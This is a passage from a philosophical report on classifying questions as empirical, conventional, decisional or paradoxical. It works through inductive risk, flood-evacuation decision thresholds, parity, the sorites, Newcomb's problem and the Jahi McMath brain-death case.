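Later philosophers have looked for value judgements at earlier stages of research. Henschen's *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* discusses an example from Heather Douglas, in which researchers give rats dioxin and count how many develop liver cancer. Pathologists examine slides of the rats' livers, and some slides are borderline. If they count every borderline slide as cancer, dioxin will look more dangerous and the government may regulate industry too strictly. If they count none, the government may protect the public too little. So a value judgement may affect the evidence before anybody calculates a probability.

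Henschen replies that researchers can work with upper and lower bounds. Suppose that out of 50 rats given dioxin, 15 clearly have cancer and 5 are borderline, and that out of 50 other rats, 4 clearly have it and 3 are borderline. The cancer rate is then between 30 and 40 per cent with dioxin, and between 8 and 14 per cent without it. However the pathologists classify the borderline slides, cancer is much more common in the rats given dioxin. The bounds would be less useful if the two ranges overlapped, and the pathologists would still have to judge which slides to call borderline. But the researchers can report both ends of each range, and someone else can decide how cautious to be.

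Isaac Levi raised another objection to Rudner, distinguishing deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. In his view, only decisions about how to act require weighing practical consequences, and scientists, in their role as scientists, have to decide only what to believe. Henschen gives the discovery of the Higgs boson as an example. Physicists decided they had enough evidence to believe in the particle, and they did not need to ask whom a mistake would hurt.

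This is more convincing for particle physics than for flood warnings. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that Rudner's critics found real faults in his argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Suppose a forecasting office can issue only a yellow, an orange or a red warning. A forecaster who thinks there is a 28 per cent chance of a flood has to choose a colour, and she may reasonably consider what will happen if people take the warning too lightly. Jeffrey could say that she should publish the 28 per cent, but she might have good reason to think most people would ignore a number.

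### The decision threshold

If the forecaster does publish a probability, a council still has to decide what to do with it. The council can make two kinds of mistake, and the right decision depends on how bad each one is.

Let p be the probability that a river will flood a village tonight. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, in which the council evacuates the village and no flood comes. Let M be the loss from a miss, in which the flood comes and everyone is still at home. M includes only losses that evacuation would have prevented, so it excludes damage to things left in the houses, such as carpets.

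If the council evacuates, the probability of a false alarm is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it does not evacuate, the expected cost is pM. It should therefore evacuate if

pM > (1 − p)F.

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, so the council should evacuate if

p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, which follows from a more general rule in Jeffrey's paper for choosing between two actions. It depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other, so the councillors do not have to put a separate figure on how bad each one is. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent.

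Suppose two councillors, Anna and Ben, accept the forecaster's estimate of 5 per cent. Anna thinks a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and Ben thinks it would be 9 times as bad. The table sets the harm of a false alarm at 1.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | 1 to 99 | 1 to 9 |
| Decision threshold | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost of evacuating | 0.95 | 0.95 |
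| Expected cost of not evacuating | 4.95 | 0.45 |
| Choice | Evacuate | Don't evacuate |

Anna and Ben disagree about what to do, even though they agree about the river. A better forecast would end their disagreement only if it moved the probability outside the range between their thresholds. At 20 per cent both would evacuate, and at 0.5 per cent neither would. So more evidence can sometimes end a dispute about a decision, even if the people involved never agree about how much each mistake matters.

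Anna and Ben may disagree partly about empirical questions, which they can investigate. Perhaps she expects a flood to kill ten people and he expects it to kill one, or he has read that frail people sometimes die during evacuations. But suppose they come to agree that evacuating before a flood would save three lives on average, and that a false alarm would make 400 people lose a night's sleep. They could still disagree about how many nights' sleep are worth giving up to save a life, and they can't settle that by checking the river records. A company has to make a similar judgement when it decides how small a risk must be before it releases an AI system.

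The formula also assumes that people should minimise their expected costs. For cases in which nobody can justify a probability, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a different rule, *minimax*, under which people choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Anna and Ben both think a miss is worse than a false alarm, so under this rule they would evacuate however unlikely the flood was, and the villagers would spend many nights in a school gymnasium. Jeffrey called the rule a counsel of extreme pessimism, but he thought maximum caution was sometimes wise, and he had no account of when. Someone who uses the threshold has therefore already decided to go by expected costs.

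### When neither option is better

Anna and Ben could each say how much worse a miss would be. In other cases, a person may know a lot about two options and still be unable to rank them. One example in Chang (2002), *The possibility of parity*, is the choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues, contrary to the usual assumption, that two careers can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose a woman has thought hard about careers in accounting and skydiving, and neither seems better for her. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But when the accountancy firm offers her another £500 a year, she still doesn't think accounting is better. So the two careers were not equally good. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument.

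One possible explanation is that the careers are incomparable. Chang rejects this with her "chaining argument". She starts with a skydiving job so dangerous and badly paid that accounting is obviously better, then improves it in tiny steps until it becomes the job the woman is considering. Accounting was comparable with the first job, and it seems no tiny improvement could make two comparable things incomparable. If so, accounting is comparable with the last job too. Since neither is better and they are not equal, Chang concludes that there is a fourth possibility, being *on a par*.

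Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chaining argument looks like the sorites paradox. If it is vague which jobs are comparable with accounting, the chain of tiny steps is no more reliable than the same reasoning about grains of sand. If it is precise, someone who thinks the careers are incomparable can say that one of the steps crosses the line between comparable and incomparable. This objection is a serious problem for the chaining argument, but not for the small-improvement argument.

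Chang argues that the woman's difficulty is more than vagueness in the word "better", because an arbitrary ruling would leave the real question open. If a builders' merchant rules that a heap contains at least a thousand grains, there is nothing more to find out about whether 900 grains are a heap. But if the woman rules that skydiving counts as the better career, she can still wonder how the two careers really compare.

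Whether Chang or her critics are right matters less for classifying the question. If the careers are on a par, incomparable or only vaguely ranked, the woman's reasons do not determine which to take, and she has to choose. If one career were better and she did not know which, she would instead have something to discover. Chang denies that all hard choices are like this, but that possibility is difficult to rule out in any particular case.

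The small-improvement argument also suggests a practical test. Suppose a council can't decide between a road that would destroy an old wood and one that would pass close to a school. If the councillors would take whichever route was £10,000 cheaper, they regard the two as about equal and could toss a coin. If a £10,000 saving wouldn't settle the choice, they don't regard the routes as equal, and a coin would be a strange way to decide. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that people are free to choose between options on a par in a different sense than when the options are equal or incomparable. She also argues that giving each option a range of values instead of a single number can't represent parity, so replacing the costs in the threshold formula with ranges would not capture it.

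### If moral questions have true answers

A *moral realist* believes that moral questions have true answers that do not depend on what anybody thinks or chooses. She could object that Anna and Ben need to discover the answer to their question, as they would the height of the river, rather than decide it. In her view, either a miss is about 99 times as bad as a false alarm or it isn't, and at least one of the two people is wrong.

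The objection is easiest to accept for questions that people once answered very badly. Legislators in many countries decided to make slavery legal, but hardly anyone now thinks that their decision made it right. If the question of whether some people may own others had simply needed a decision, it is hard to see how those legislators could have been mistaken.

A question can have an answer that nobody knows how to find. The far side of the moon had mountains long before anyone could look at it. If the realist could not name any evidence that both Anna and Ben would accept, a follower of Carnap might suspect that there was nothing to discover, but her failure would show only that the two councillors have no shared method. Moral disagreements are also not always as hard to resolve as Carnap's dispute about numbers, since arguments helped to persuade many people that slavery was wrong.

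Realism also allows for choice. A realist can agree with Chang that some options are on a par, in which case the true answer to "Which is better?" is "Neither". The woman would know everything about the two careers and still have to choose between them.

Even if there is a single true answer, the council has to act before anyone has found it, because the river may flood tonight. If the councillors wait for philosophers to agree, the villagers will stay at home, which is what Ben wanted. So somebody has to choose a ratio even though Anna and Ben have no shared method for finding the right one.

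This reply is correct, but it proves less than it may seem to. Weinberg's licensing boards also had to act before they had the evidence, but deciding whether to grant the licence did not settle how well the cooling system worked. The village also faces two questions. "Which ratio shall we use tonight?" needs a decision whether or not realism is true, but "Which ratio is right?" needs one only if realism is false. If realism is true, the second question, like Goldbach's conjecture, has an answer that observation alone can't supply and nobody can look up, so it does not fit any of the four kinds well.

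The difference affects how people should treat a decision after they make it. Nobody could later show that the council had chosen wrongly if it had only been naming a street. But if there is a right ratio, Anna may be able to show next year that the council used the wrong one, so the council should write down its reasons and listen to her. People who reject realism can have similar reasons to reopen a decision, for instance if they find it conflicts with other things they care about.

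A realist who is unsure of the answer cannot always avoid choosing by averaging the possibilities, because the result can depend on the scale she uses. Suppose she thinks Anna and Ben are equally likely to be right. If she sets the harm of a false alarm at 1 on both views, the harm of a miss is 99 or 9, which averages 54. The threshold is then 1/55, or about 1.8 per cent, so she should evacuate at 5 per cent. If she instead sets the harm of a miss at 1 on both views, the harm of a false alarm is 1/99 or 1/9, which averages about 0.061. The threshold is then about 5.7 per cent, so she should not evacuate. Anna's and Ben's ratios do not determine which scale to use, so she has to choose unless she has some other reason to prefer one.

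Rudner thought that science needed a "science of ethics" to work out which value judgements scientists ought to make, but he expected that even getting it properly started would take many generations.

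## Questions whose every answer seems unacceptable

Every answer to a paradoxical question conflicts with something we have strong reason to believe, so the question can trouble a person even if she has nobody to argue with. By contrast, Anna would evacuate the village and Ben would not, but each is content with their own answer.

A question whose every answer seems unacceptable usually comes from a *paradox*. Lycan (2010), in *What, exactly, is a paradox?*, quotes a standard definition from Mark Sainsbury, in which premises that seem true lead, by steps that seem valid, to a conclusion that seems unacceptable. Anyone who responds to the paradox has to either accept a conclusion that seems absurd or find fault with a premise or step that seems sound.

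### Barbers, bad algebra and the liar

Quine (1976), in *The Ways of Paradox*, divides paradoxes into three kinds, according to what people find when they examine the argument.

A *veridical* paradox has a conclusion that sounds absurd but is true. Suppose a village barber shaves all the men in the village who do not shave themselves, and no other men there. Does he shave himself? He can't, because he shaves only men who do not shave themselves, but he also can't leave himself unshaved, because he shaves all such men. So no village can contain such a barber. This is a little surprising because the story sounds so ordinary, but people can accept it without changing any of their other beliefs.

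A *falsidical* paradox has a false conclusion and a mistake in the argument. Quine's example is a proof that 2 = 1, which he credits to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. Let x = 1. Then:

x² = x

x² − 1 = x − 1

x + 1 = 1

The third line comes from dividing both sides of the second by x − 1. Since x is 1, the third line implies that 2 equals 1. But x − 1 is zero, and division by zero is undefined. The second line was true only because both sides were zero.

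Quine calls the third kind an *antinomy*, in which accepted ways of reasoning produce a contradiction without an obvious mistake. The German logician Kurt Grelling devised one in 1908. Some adjectives describe themselves: "short" is a short word, and "English" is an English word. Others, such as "long" and "German", do not, and Grelling called these *heterological*. Is "heterological" heterological? If it is, it describes itself, so it is not heterological. If it is not, it does not describe itself, so it is heterological.

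We resolved the barber paradox by denying that the barber exists, but we can hardly deny that the word "heterological" exists, since Grelling defined it. The argument relies on the principle that an adjective is true of a thing exactly when the thing is as the adjective describes it, so that "red" is true of red things and nothing else. Quine concludes that we have to abandon or restrict this principle, even though it seems to be just what "true of" means.

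The *liar* paradox arises from the sentence "This sentence is false", which is true if it is false, and false if it is true. A similar problem seems to arise for "This sentence is not true", even if sentences can be neither true nor false. If this second sentence is neither, then it is not true, which is what it says, so it seems to be true after all.

Quine's remedy, based on work by Bertrand Russell and Alfred Tarski, is to attach a number to every use of "true" and "false". People may call a sentence true₁ only if every such word inside it has a number lower than 1, and the same rule applies to higher numbers. The liar sentence would be ungrammatical under this rule because it applies "false" to a sentence containing that same "false", with the same number. Quine admits that this is artificial but prefers it to giving up the word "true" altogether.

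Other philosophers prefer to keep the ordinary word and accept the contradiction. *Dialetheists*, such as Graham Priest, believe that some contradictions are true, and Weber, in *Paradoxes and Inconsistent Mathematics*, holds that the conclusion of a genuine paradox, if there are any, would be a true contradiction. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey (*Survey Results*), only 12 per cent of the 925 who answered accepted or leaned towards actual true contradictions, and 71 per cent thought them impossible. Valor (2015) describes another response, the "mystic" view that antinomies are unsolvable and show the limits of human thought.

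The classification of a paradox can change over time. Quine writes that "One man's antinomy is another man's falsidical paradox", and Zeno's argument that a fast runner can never catch a slow one is an example. Each time the fast runner reaches the place where the slow runner was, she has moved on. Suppose Achilles runs ten times as fast as a tortoise that starts 100 metres ahead. He has to run 100 metres, then 10, then 1, then a tenth of a metre, and so on without end. The argument relies on the assumption that infinitely many stretches must take for ever to run. But these stretches add up to 111 and one-ninth metres, which Achilles covers in a finite time. We now see this mistake, so for us the argument is a falsidical paradox, but Quine suspects that it was a real antinomy in Zeno's day.

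Lycan thinks this dependence on what people know makes the division into kinds rather pointless. A valid argument shows only that certain claims cannot all be true. The person presenting it chooses one claim to deny and calls that denial the conclusion, but someone else can deny a different one. Calling a paradox veridical therefore assumes that one's own choice is right. Lycan prefers to treat a paradox as an *inconsistent set*, a group of claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true.

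On Lycan's view, paradoxes come in degrees. If one claim in the set is clearly less plausible than the others, people can drop it without much regret. If all the claims are equally and extremely plausible, the paradox is as hard as the liar paradox. If they are equally plausible but none is very plausible, Lycan sees only competing theories.

### Choosing what to give up

Rescher (2009) turns the same idea into a method in *The Nature of Apories*. Someone using it lists the conflicting claims and identifies each one that could be given up to make the rest consistent. They then drop the least plausible claim and give a reason for dropping it.

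One example is a stick that looks bent but feels straight. We normally trust both our eyes and our hands, but here we can't trust both. If the stick is standing in water, most people trust their hands, and they can explain that the stick looks bent because light changes direction as it leaves the water. Without such an explanation, trusting touch over sight would just be prejudice.

Often no answer is clearly the best. Greek philosophers found three claims plausible: good conduct is pointless unless it makes people happy, good conduct is not pointless, and good conduct doesn't always make people happy. These claims can't all be true, but logic alone doesn't determine which to reject. The Stoics rejected the first. Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, rejected the second, dismissing morality as whatever the rulers want. Plato and the Epicureans rejected the third, insisting that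 good conduct does make people happy, at least if they are fully rational. Designers of AI systems face the same kind of conflict in the shutdown problem, where several reasonable requirements for a system that people can switch off seem impossible to meet together.

Rescher's method puts existing beliefs in order, but he does not claim that it leads to the truth. If those beliefs are poor, the result may be too. He also advises against dropping every claim in the set, since that would leave more questions unanswered than necessary.

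Sometimes the claims turn out to be consistent. In *The Aporetic Structure of Philosophical Problems*, Barz applies Rescher's approach to a man who thinks he knows that he is sitting at his desk. If he knows that, he must also know that he isn't a brain in a vat that a mad scientist is feeding the experience of sitting at a desk. But he can't know this, because everything would seem the same to him if he were one. Some philosophers deny that knowing about the desk requires knowing about the vat, others say he does know he isn't in a vat, and a few deny that he knows about the desk. *Contextualists* answer that "know" changes its meaning between the claims, which would make much of the conflict verbal.

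Barz thinks nobody can compare the drawbacks of these answers from a neutral position. One person gives great weight to common sense and another to a simple theory, so they reasonably prefer different answers. This makes choosing an answer look like a decision, but Barz denies that it is a matter of taste. Nobody can be argued out of preferring coffee to tea, but people can ask whether it is rational to trust common sense so much, and can change their minds about it.

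### The dangerous lane again

The single dangerous kilometre per hour from the beginning of this report makes a good test of the method. Written as a set, the claims are:

1. Traffic on the lane is not dangerous at 20 km/h.
2. Traffic on the lane is dangerous at 120 km/h.
3. If traffic is not dangerous at one speed, it is not dangerous at one kilometre per hour more.
4. A hundred steps of valid reasoning from true claims lead to a true claim.

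If we start from 20 and apply the third claim a hundred times, we conclude that traffic is not dangerous at 120, which contradicts the second claim. Philosophers have defended nearly every possible solution to this sorites paradox.

| What to give up | Main theory | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 or claim 2 | *Nihilism*: vague words fail to mark out anything real | People lose a distinction they use every day |
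| Claim 3 | *Epistemicism*: there is an exact dangerous speed, but nobody can find out what it is | Something about how people use the word "dangerous" would have to fix that speed |
| Claim 3 | *Supervaluationism*: there are many acceptable places to draw the line | It is true that some speed is the first dangerous one, but not true of any particular speed |
| Claim 4 | *Degree theory*: sentences can be partly true | The exact line has gone, but every speed needs an exact degree of truth |
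| The assumption that "dangerous" keeps one meaning | *Contextualism*: the line moves as people consider each case | The argument seems just as strong when everyone agrees to hold the meaning fixed |

Supervaluationism counts a sentence as true if it is true wherever speakers may draw the line for a vague word. Suppose English speakers may draw the line between safe and dangerous speeds anywhere from 50 to 90 km/h. "The lane is dangerous at 100" is true wherever they draw it, so it is true. "The lane is dangerous at 73" is true on some of these lines and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. "There is a first dangerous speed" is also true, because every line makes some speed the first. Many people find it very odd that this sentence is true when no particular speed can truly be called the first.

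In the simplest degree theory, "The lane is dangerous" might be completely false at 20 km/h and become truer by 0.01 with each additional km/h. Each step in the argument loses at most 0.01 of the truth, which is hardly noticeable, and a hundred steps lose all of it. But at 70 km/h the sentence is half true, and so is its denial. The usual rules then make "The lane is dangerous and it isn't" half true as well, though it looks like a contradiction. It is also hard to see why the figure at 73 km/h should be 0.53 and not 0.54.

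The third of the four claims is probably the weakest. Hardly anybody disputes the first two, which each describe one speed, but the third combines a hundred claims, one for each step. In a raffle with a hundred tickets, it is reasonable to expect any given ticket to lose, but not to expect them all to lose. Similarly, each step can look safe although they can't all be. This explains why we are inclined to believe the third claim, but it doesn't show that one particular step is like the winning ticket, which is what epistemicists and their opponents disagree about.

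PhilPapers also asked whether vagueness is a matter of what we know, what our words mean or how the world is. Of the 1,431 philosophers who answered, 52 per cent favoured meaning, 24 per cent knowledge and 21 per cent the world, and some chose more than one. Supervaluationists usually favour meaning, and epistemicists usually favour knowledge.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem about choice that Robert Nozick published in 1969. You may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time guessed what you would do. She put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. You know all this, but not what she predicted.

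| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only the closed box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) works out the average winnings for each choice. If you take one box, there is a 99 per cent chance that the predictor foresaw it, so the expected value is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

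If you take both, there is a 99 per cent chance that the closed box is empty, so the expected value is

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

That seems an overwhelming reason to take only one box. But the predictor has already left, and nothing you do now can change what is in the box. If it is full, taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 instead of nothing, so either way you are $1,000 better off taking both.

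The two arguments conflict even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these sums, taking one box and taking both have equal expected values when she is right 50.05 per cent of the time, and taking one box has the higher one if she is right more often.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the act with the highest expected value given that you do it, so it favours taking one box. *Causal decision theory* counts only what your act would bring about, and standard versions favour taking both. Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* includes an example that shows the appeal of the causal theory. In it, smoking is harmless, but one gene tends to cause both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. A woman who wants to smoke may worry when she learns this, but giving up cigarettes would not remove the gene. Causal theorists say that, similarly, leaving $1,000 behind won't put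 a million in the box.

One-boxers challenge causal theorists by asking, "Why ain'cha rich?" People who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the comparison is unfair because nearly all the one-boxers had a full box in front of them. Among people with a full box, those who take both leave with $1,000 more.

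The philosopher Arif Ahmed, an evidential theorist, agrees that a fair comparison should involve people with equal opportunities, but he measures opportunities by what people can expect given what they intend to do. Everyone who faces the boxes has the same opportunities in that sense, and the one-boxers still end up richer on average. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a book that Ahmed edited, Spencer objects that, by that measure, we could give poor people the opportunity to become rich by falsely persuading them that hard work would make them rich.

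Rescher's method helps to separate the possible answers to Newcomb's problem by which plausible claim each one rejects. It is plausible that people should choose the act with the higher expected value, conditional on doing it, which supports taking one box. It is equally plausible that they should choose the act that leaves them better off however the things they can't affect turn out, which supports taking two. Somebody could apparently face this choice, and nobody can be required both to take one box and to take two. Causal theorists reject the first principle, and evidential theorists reject the second.

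José Luis Bermúdez argues that no ideally rational person could face the choice, and J. L. Mackie thought that no conceivable situation fits everything the story is naturally taken to mean. Spohn, a two-boxer for decades, now tries to keep the causal theory and still take one box. He thinks your decision may already exist, as a settled commitment, when the predictor examines you. The decision then causes both her prediction and your act, so a rational person should be committed to one box from the start. Spohn concedes that it sounds strange to have decided something before thinking about it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with Spohn's account.

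People disagree about whether Newcomb's problem is a paradox. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes the two lines of reasoning as contradictory and therefore suggestive of a paradox. Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but they split almost evenly on what it was, and each half thought the other was being silly.

Neal thinks the question has a clear answer once we specify exactly how the predictor works. If she relies on statistical patterns in what people like you have done, you should take both boxes. Near-perfect prediction would require her to simulate your thoughts in detail. You might then be the simulation, in which case your choice would determine what she puts in the box, and you should take only that box. Neal concludes that causal decision theory gives the right answer in both versions.

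This is a good reason to ask how the predictor works before arguing about the boxes. But it may not persuade an evidential theorist, who can point out that one-boxers still leave richer on average in the statistical version. Neal hopes a realistic description will make the causal answer clear to everyone, but the realistic version still contains both conflicting principles.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the latest large survey of philosophers, 1,071 respondents answered the question about Newcomb's problem. Of these, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 31 per cent gave some other response. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. This division suggests that each principle has strong support, though it doesn't prove that the problem has no good answer, since half of a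 profession can be wrong. By this report's definition, that support makes the question paradoxical for now, even for someone who feels sure they would take both boxes.

### Questions to dissolve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, thinks some questions persist because the people who ask them are confused. In *Wrong Questions*, on the website Read the Sequences, he suggests that you can recognise such a question because you can't imagine any state of the world that would answer it. He advises people to *dissolve* the question instead of answering it, by explaining how their minds produce the impression that there is something to answer.

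One example is whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. This is a verbal dispute, like the one about the squirrel, and Yudkowsky argues that no fact about the world would make "sound" really mean only the vibrations or only the experience. Dissolving the question also requires explaining why it still seems open. Perhaps vibrations and hearing occur together so often that people get used to giving one answer for both, and still expect one when there are vibrations but nobody hears them.

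Nobody is likely to find out what went through Queen Elizabeth I's mind when she woke on her fortieth birthday, but it is easy to imagine answers, so Yudkowsky sees nothing wrong with the question. He is much more suspicious of "Why does anything exist at all?", because he can't imagine what a satisfactory answer would look like.

People may dismiss a real question as confused because they lack the imagination to see an acceptable answer. For centuries, people struggled to see how the universe could be finite without having an edge, or what could lie beyond an edge. In the nineteenth century, Bernhard Riemann described spaces that are finite but have no edge, much as the surface of a globe has a limited area but no border. Anyone who had called the question confused before then would have been too hasty, because people lacked the necessary geometry.

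People also disagree about what they can imagine, as with free will, another of Yudkowsky's examples. He asks what state of affairs could correspond to having it. *Compatibilists*, who think free will is possible even if earlier causes determine every choice, can answer, much as the first magistrate did, that free will is the ability to do what one wants. In the PhilPapers survey, 59 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards compatibilism.

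Explaining why people ask a question also may not show that it has no answer. If a psychologist discovered exactly why people find consciousness puzzling, we could still wonder whether mice have experiences. And some conflicts may not come from confusion. Barz, replying to a similar view held by the philosopher Peter Hacker, argues that the basic ideas behind philosophical problems are inconsistent, so clarifying them will not be enough and we will have to change some of them.

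Yudkowsky's standard for success partly answers these objections. He points out that declaring that nothing really exists would leave him as confused as before about why anything does. So anyone who calls a question wrong should also be able to explain why, and the question should then stop troubling other people.

### Paradoxical or only difficult

A question can be extremely hard without being paradoxical. Nobody has settled Goldbach's conjecture, but mathematicians could accept either answer. Weinberg's question of whether a low dose of radiation causes mutations in mice is also hard, but neither answer would be absurd.

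Vagueness alone does not make a paradox. A resident who is asked whether the lane is dangerous at 73 km/h can say that it is a borderline case. She faces a paradox only if she also believes that one extra kilometre per hour can never turn a safe lane into a dangerous one. A badly phrased question, like the one about the barber, usually just needs to be corrected.

People also call an answer unacceptable when they mean that it would be painful. A council that has to run a road through an old wood or past a school may hate both routes. The decision is hard, but it involves no contradiction, because everything the council knows about the wood and the school can be true at once.

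The best check is to try to write down the inconsistent set of beliefs. If nobody can say which beliefs each answer conflicts with, the question is probably difficult in some other way. The check can still mislead a beginner. Someone who has never learned why we can't divide by zero could write out De Morgan's proof as a set of claims and find each one plausible. She should show it to a mathematician before concluding that arithmetic is inconsistent.

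## How to take a mixed question apart

Each of the tests described so far finds only one kind of part, so a mixed question needs several of them. For example, writing out a set of beliefs may expose a paradox, but it won't show whether a law already answers part of the question. The six steps below combine tests from different traditions and are not an established method.

1. *State who disputes what.* Write down who the parties are, which sentence they disagree about and what each of them wants to happen. As with the dangerous road, the sentence alone won't show why they disagree.
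2. *Bar the contested word.* The parties stop using it, as in Chalmers's method of elimination, and list what they still disagree about. This comes early because two people can't look for evidence together while they use a word differently. Each item on the list then goes through the remaining steps separately.
3. *Ask what observation would move each party.* If both can name one, the item is at least partly empirical. If only one can, the other person's disagreement lies elsewhere. This comes before any argument about values because checking a fact is often easier than changing what somebody cares about.
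4. *Ask whether an adopted rule already fixes the answer.* If it does, nobody has to choose again. A party who knows the rule and still objects is asking what the rule should be, which goes on the list as a separate item.
5. *Ask whether the parties would still differ if they agreed on all the facts and words.* If they would, and no rule settles the item, it probably needs a decision. This step catches choices that people have presented as findings.
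6. *Check whether the claims they share are consistent.* If not, every answer will seem wrong to both parties, and each may blame the other. This comes last because many apparent conflicts disappear once the words are clear.

### When two tests give different results

When an item gives conflicting results, it usually still has two parts, so the first thing to try is splitting it again. For example, a driver and a police officer may disagree about whether she is over the alcohol limit. A breath test would sway both of them, which suggests an empirical question, but a law fixes the limit, which suggests a conventional one. Both results are right, because the amount of alcohol in her breath is empirical and the amount the law allows is conventional.

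If a mixed question won't split, it helps to consider how each test can go wrong. A positive result is usually better evidence than a negative one. Two people who name an observation that would change both their views have shown that evidence matters to their dispute, but if they can't name one, they may only lack imagination, like those who could not conceive of a finite universe without an edge.

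The fifth step is probably the least reliable, because people have to predict what they would think in a situation they have never been in. A councillor may sincerely say that he would oppose a roundabout whatever the crash file showed, and then change his mind when he reads it. His response to the file is better evidence than his prediction.

If the results still conflict, the parties can write down both labels and start with work that would be useful under either. For example, someone who can't tell whether she and her neighbour disagree about a fact or a priority loses little by spending an afternoon checking the records.

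### Jahi McMath

"Is a patient whose whole brain has stopped functioning dead?" is a good question for trying the procedure. It hardly arose for most of history, because a person whose brain stops functioning also stops breathing, and the heart soon stops too. Without a heartbeat, the brain dies within minutes. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) explains that mechanical ventilators broke this connection in the twentieth century. A ventilator can keep air moving through the lungs, and the heart may go on beating after the brain has stopped functioning.

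In December 2013, thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath had surgery at a hospital in Oakland, California, to help her breathe in her sleep. Afterwards she lost a lot of blood and her heart stopped. Three days later, her heart was beating again and she was on a ventilator, but her doctors declared her brain-dead and said they would withdraw the ventilator. Her family objected. According to *Re A (A Child) and the United Kingdom Code of Practice*, her parents believed as Christians that death comes when the heart stops.

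A court-appointed neurologist found that Jahi McMath's brain had no electrical activity or blood flow and that she could not breathe without the ventilator. The judge ruled that she was dead under California law. Her mother later moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows a religious exemption from being declared brain-dead. Her heart stopped in June 2018, but her California death certificate gives the date as 12 December 2013.

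The dispute was mainly between the hospital, which wanted to turn off the ventilator, and McMath's mother, who wanted to keep it on. Barring the word "dead" is not enough, because other words express the same disagreement. The hospital spoke of treating a dead body, and the family called the ventilator life support. Without these words, both sides could agree that McMath's heart was beating and that a machine was helping her breathe. They could still disagree about whether her brain might recover, what the law required, and whether the hospital ought to continue.

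### The state of the brain

*A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), by the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, described how to recognise a brain that has permanently stopped functioning. The patient does not respond even to intense pain. Doctors watch for any movement or breathing for at least an hour, and turn off the respirator for three minutes to see whether the patient tries to breathe. They check for reflexes, such as the pupils' reaction to bright light. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity confirms the finding. The doctors repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later, and must rule out low body temperature and drugs such as barbiturates, which could make the results misleading.

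Whether a patient shows these signs is an empirical question, and so is whether anyone who shows them can recover. In 2014 the lawyer for McMath's family said that new tests had found blood flow and electrical activity in her brain. The court's neurologist replied that this did not refute his diagnosis. According to *When does life end?*, another neurologist, Alan Shewmon, thought she had never been brain-dead. He thought her brain had been getting too little blood for the tests to detect but enough to heal partly, and that she had regained minimal consciousness. The hospital stood by its diagnosis. The two sides may never settle this dispute, but it is empirical because it is about what happened inside her brain.

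Not everything the family believed depended on the brain tests. If death comes when the heart stops, McMath was alive in 2014 whatever a brain scan showed.

The phrase "whole brain" in the question also does not describe every patient whom doctors declare brain-dead. The neurologist James Bernat reports in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023) that up to half of patients who meet the standard American criteria keep some function in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. It still releases enough of a hormone to prevent diabetes insipidus, a condition in which the body loses too much water.

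### The legal definition

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980) as a model statute for US states to adopt. The American Bar Association approved it in 1981. Under the act, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Pope's *Brain Death Statutes* cites the commission's count that 40 of 56 jurisdictions have adopted the act, and adds that the other 16 have similar rules.

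In most of the country, then, anyone can look up whether the law counts complete and irreversible loss of brain function as death. New Jersey adopted a religious exemption in 1991. According to Bernat, if a family can document that the patient's religion rejects brain death, doctors there must determine death by circulation and breathing. California and New Jersey could therefore treat McMath differently without disagreeing about the condition of her brain.

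The statute leaves the choice of medical tests to doctors. In 1972 the legal scholars Alexander Capron and Leon Kass had proposed writing laws this way. Clinton describes how they divided the definition of death into four levels, from the basic concept down to particular tests. The examples in the table come from the history of brain death, and the last column applies the four kinds of question.

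| Level | Example | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Basic concept | Death is the end of the organism as a whole | Disputed |
| General standard | Irreversible loss of all brain functions | Conventional once a state adopts it |
| Operational criteria | No response, breathing or reflexes | Conventional once doctors adopt them; whether they fit the standard is mostly empirical |
| Specific test | Turning off the respirator for three minutes | Whether the patient breathes is empirical |

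The judge had to answer only the legal question and the medical one it depended on. McMath's mother could accept that he had read the statute correctly and still think the statute was a bad law.

### What the definition is for

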